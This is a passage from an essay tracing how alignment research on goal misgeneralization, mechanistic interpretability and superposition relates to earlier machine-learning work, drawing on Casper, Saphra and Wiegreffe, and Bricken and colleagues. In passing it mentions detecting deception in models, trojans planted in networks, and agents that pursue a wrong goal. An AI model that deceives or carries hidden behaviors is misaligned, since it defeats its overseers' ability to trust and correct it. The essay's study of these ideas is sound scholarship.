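| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Meta-learning; inverse reinforcement learning | Torralba and Efros, Beery, Zech |
| Koch and colleagues, 2021 | Beery; invariant risk minimization | Geirhos, D'Amour, Torralba and Efros (all added later); de Haan |
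| *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022 | D'Amour, Zech | Geirhos, de Haan |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Yun | Andrew Ng's lecture notes |

Later researchers made the missing connection between the alignment papers and their machine-learning predecessors. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) discusses causal confusion and goal misgeneralization side by side, and treats the CoinRun agent as having confused running right with getting the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Geirhos, de Haan, Hubinger and Langosco.

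### Where the history got shorter

Readers who learn a subject from tutorials may never see a paper's related-work section. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022. That leaves out at least five years of work, since language researchers were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject that immediately became one of the most popular at the main computational linguistics conferences.

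Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split to a historical accident. When Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", most machine-learning researchers worked on images, and interpreting a network usually meant highlighting the pixels that had influenced its answer. Olah wanted to distinguish his study of a network's internal circuits from this work. His approach was new in computer vision, but when he and others turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where researchers already studied individual neurons, trained probes and changed a network's activations to test what caused its behavior.

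Activation patching is one example of lost credit. In this technique, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. Neel Nanda attributed it to a 2022 paper in a popular guide from the same year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

The two groups were isolated partly because some alignment researchers argued against publishing interpretability results, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers also didn't know about the forums where the alignment community shared its work. When the groups began to meet at conferences, language researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better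 baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older group, and much of their evidence for this clash is social media posts. Their evidence documents the frustration well but doesn't measure how much work people duplicated.

There is less evidence about how people retell the history of RLHF, but research papers do shorten it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* gives one reference for learning reward models from preferences, whereas Christiano's team had listed ten papers on ratings and rankings. A single reference is normal for a well-known method, but newcomers will have to look beyond it to find the work of Akrour or Wilson.

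### The dispute over superposition and entanglement

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, made the most detailed case that the alignment community had renamed existing ideas. In 2023 he wrote that the community's interpretability researchers were too closely tied to one another and to a few methods. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He had also co-written a survey of interpretability in which only 4 of 21 subsections drew substantially on the community's work.

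His main example was the vocabulary of polysemantic neurons and superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described representations as entangled when properties of the data are mixed across a network's neurons. Researchers then spent a decade on ways to disentangle them, producing enough work to fill a survey. Arora's 2016 paper on word senses used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition", and in 2020 Olah and colleagues used "polysemantic" and "superposition" for neurons. They acknowledged in passing that others studied essentially the same problem under the name "disentanglement", but cited none of that work there. They added that this work tended to focus on known features in models that generate data.

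Casper didn't see why that difference mattered, since a classifier can also use features from such a model. He thought the new terms had left two groups working on the same problems without learning from each other. He acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

He made similar complaints about other topics. He thought explaining a network by writing down the algorithm it runs was a lot like program synthesis, in which software writes programs automatically, and that alignment researchers had paid too little attention to how badly program synthesis scales. He also argued that detecting deception is technically almost the same as detecting trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a network. A reader who agreed with him added that causal scrubbing, the community's method for testing explanations of a network, closely resembled Geiger's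 research on causal abstraction, which the community had not engaged with deeply.

Other readers thought Casper had overstated his case. One found it possible, but far from obvious, that reverse-engineering a network requires program synthesis, and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for overlooking the connection. Another replied that deception is a fuzzier category than trojans, because it depends on how a system reasons and need not produce wildly different behavior. A third thought reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself, and Casper asked for the argument.

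A fourth reader wrote that it is normal for groups to study a topic with different terms, and that looking at a problem afresh can help a field move forward. The reader added that nobody can read everything, and that two papers about the same idea rarely do exactly the same technical thing. The reader concluded that critics should show that somebody had presented a result from an earlier paper as new, or that different terms had caused needless confusion. Casper had already said that the terminology had confused and limited him, and that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks while the alignment community had not.

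Asking for a specific earlier result is reasonable, and it resembles asking whether a programmer could build the newer method from the older paper. Bricken and colleagues offered an answer in October 2023, writing that disentanglement researchers typically look for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more. Complete disentanglement would give their layer one feature per neuron, whereas their main dictionary had eight per neuron. They argued that forcing each neuron to have one meaning would usually make a network worse, because the network would have to discard most of its features. In the same passage they recommended the survey that Casper had helped to write, so by then at least one leading team was engaging with that literature.

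Their answer rebuts the charge that superposition is just entanglement under another name, because the two ideas lead to different predictions about how many features a network has and different methods for finding them. But it doesn't separate their idea from Arora's, since his dictionary of word senses was already overcomplete. Bricken's team cited his paper for finding linear structure in word vectors, but their summary of it didn't mention that he had used the word "superposition". Casper therefore had a stronger case about Arora than about entanglement, though he gave most of his attention to entanglement.

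### What new names cost and what they brought

The softmax linear unit, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a likely case of duplicated work. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. Casper pointed out that competition between neurons was an old idea, and that Krizhevsky and colleagues had used a version of it in the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Bricken and colleagues later reported that the unit made some neurons clearer but may have made others harder to interpret. They noted that Anita Mahinpei and colleagues had found a similar side effect in a somewhat different setting. Anthropic might have anticipated the problem if it had followed that research more closely, though it would still have needed an experiment because the setting was different.

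Researchers were slow to adopt the random network as a baseline. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. This taught language researchers to check their probes against controls. Bricken's team ran one version of this check on sparse autoencoders, but Heap's comparison with random transformers came only in 2025. If more researchers had known the older lesson, they might have been more cautious about automated interpretability scores from the start.

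Mainstream researchers also give one problem several names. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists two separately named kinds of causal confusion. In the "inertia problem", a driving program that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the "copycat problem", a program that receives its past observations learns to repeat its last action.

Some new names are improvements. Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace "optimization daemon", an earlier alignment term they thought was misleading because it made a trained network sound like a person.

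The label "mechanistic interpretability" also gave newcomers a recognizable community to join. Saphra and Wiegreffe, despite their criticism, credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity. They report that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants. A training program called MATS has become a major way for people from outside machine learning to enter the field. The name doesn't fully explain this growth, because the money and the newcomers came largely from concern about advanced AI, and interest among language researchers was already growing.

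The term "goal misgeneralization" helped to distinguish agents that lose their abilities from agents that capably pursue a wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* uses this distinction to extend the older idea of causal confusion. It describes earlier studies as concerned with agents that never learn to pursue a goal, and adds that the same confusion can make an agent pursue the wrong one.

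Other researchers also used the definition to explain how their own problem differed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) points out that goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is present throughout training. A program that learns its reward from people's preferences may not have the true reward, so it can fail earlier, by learning the wrong one.
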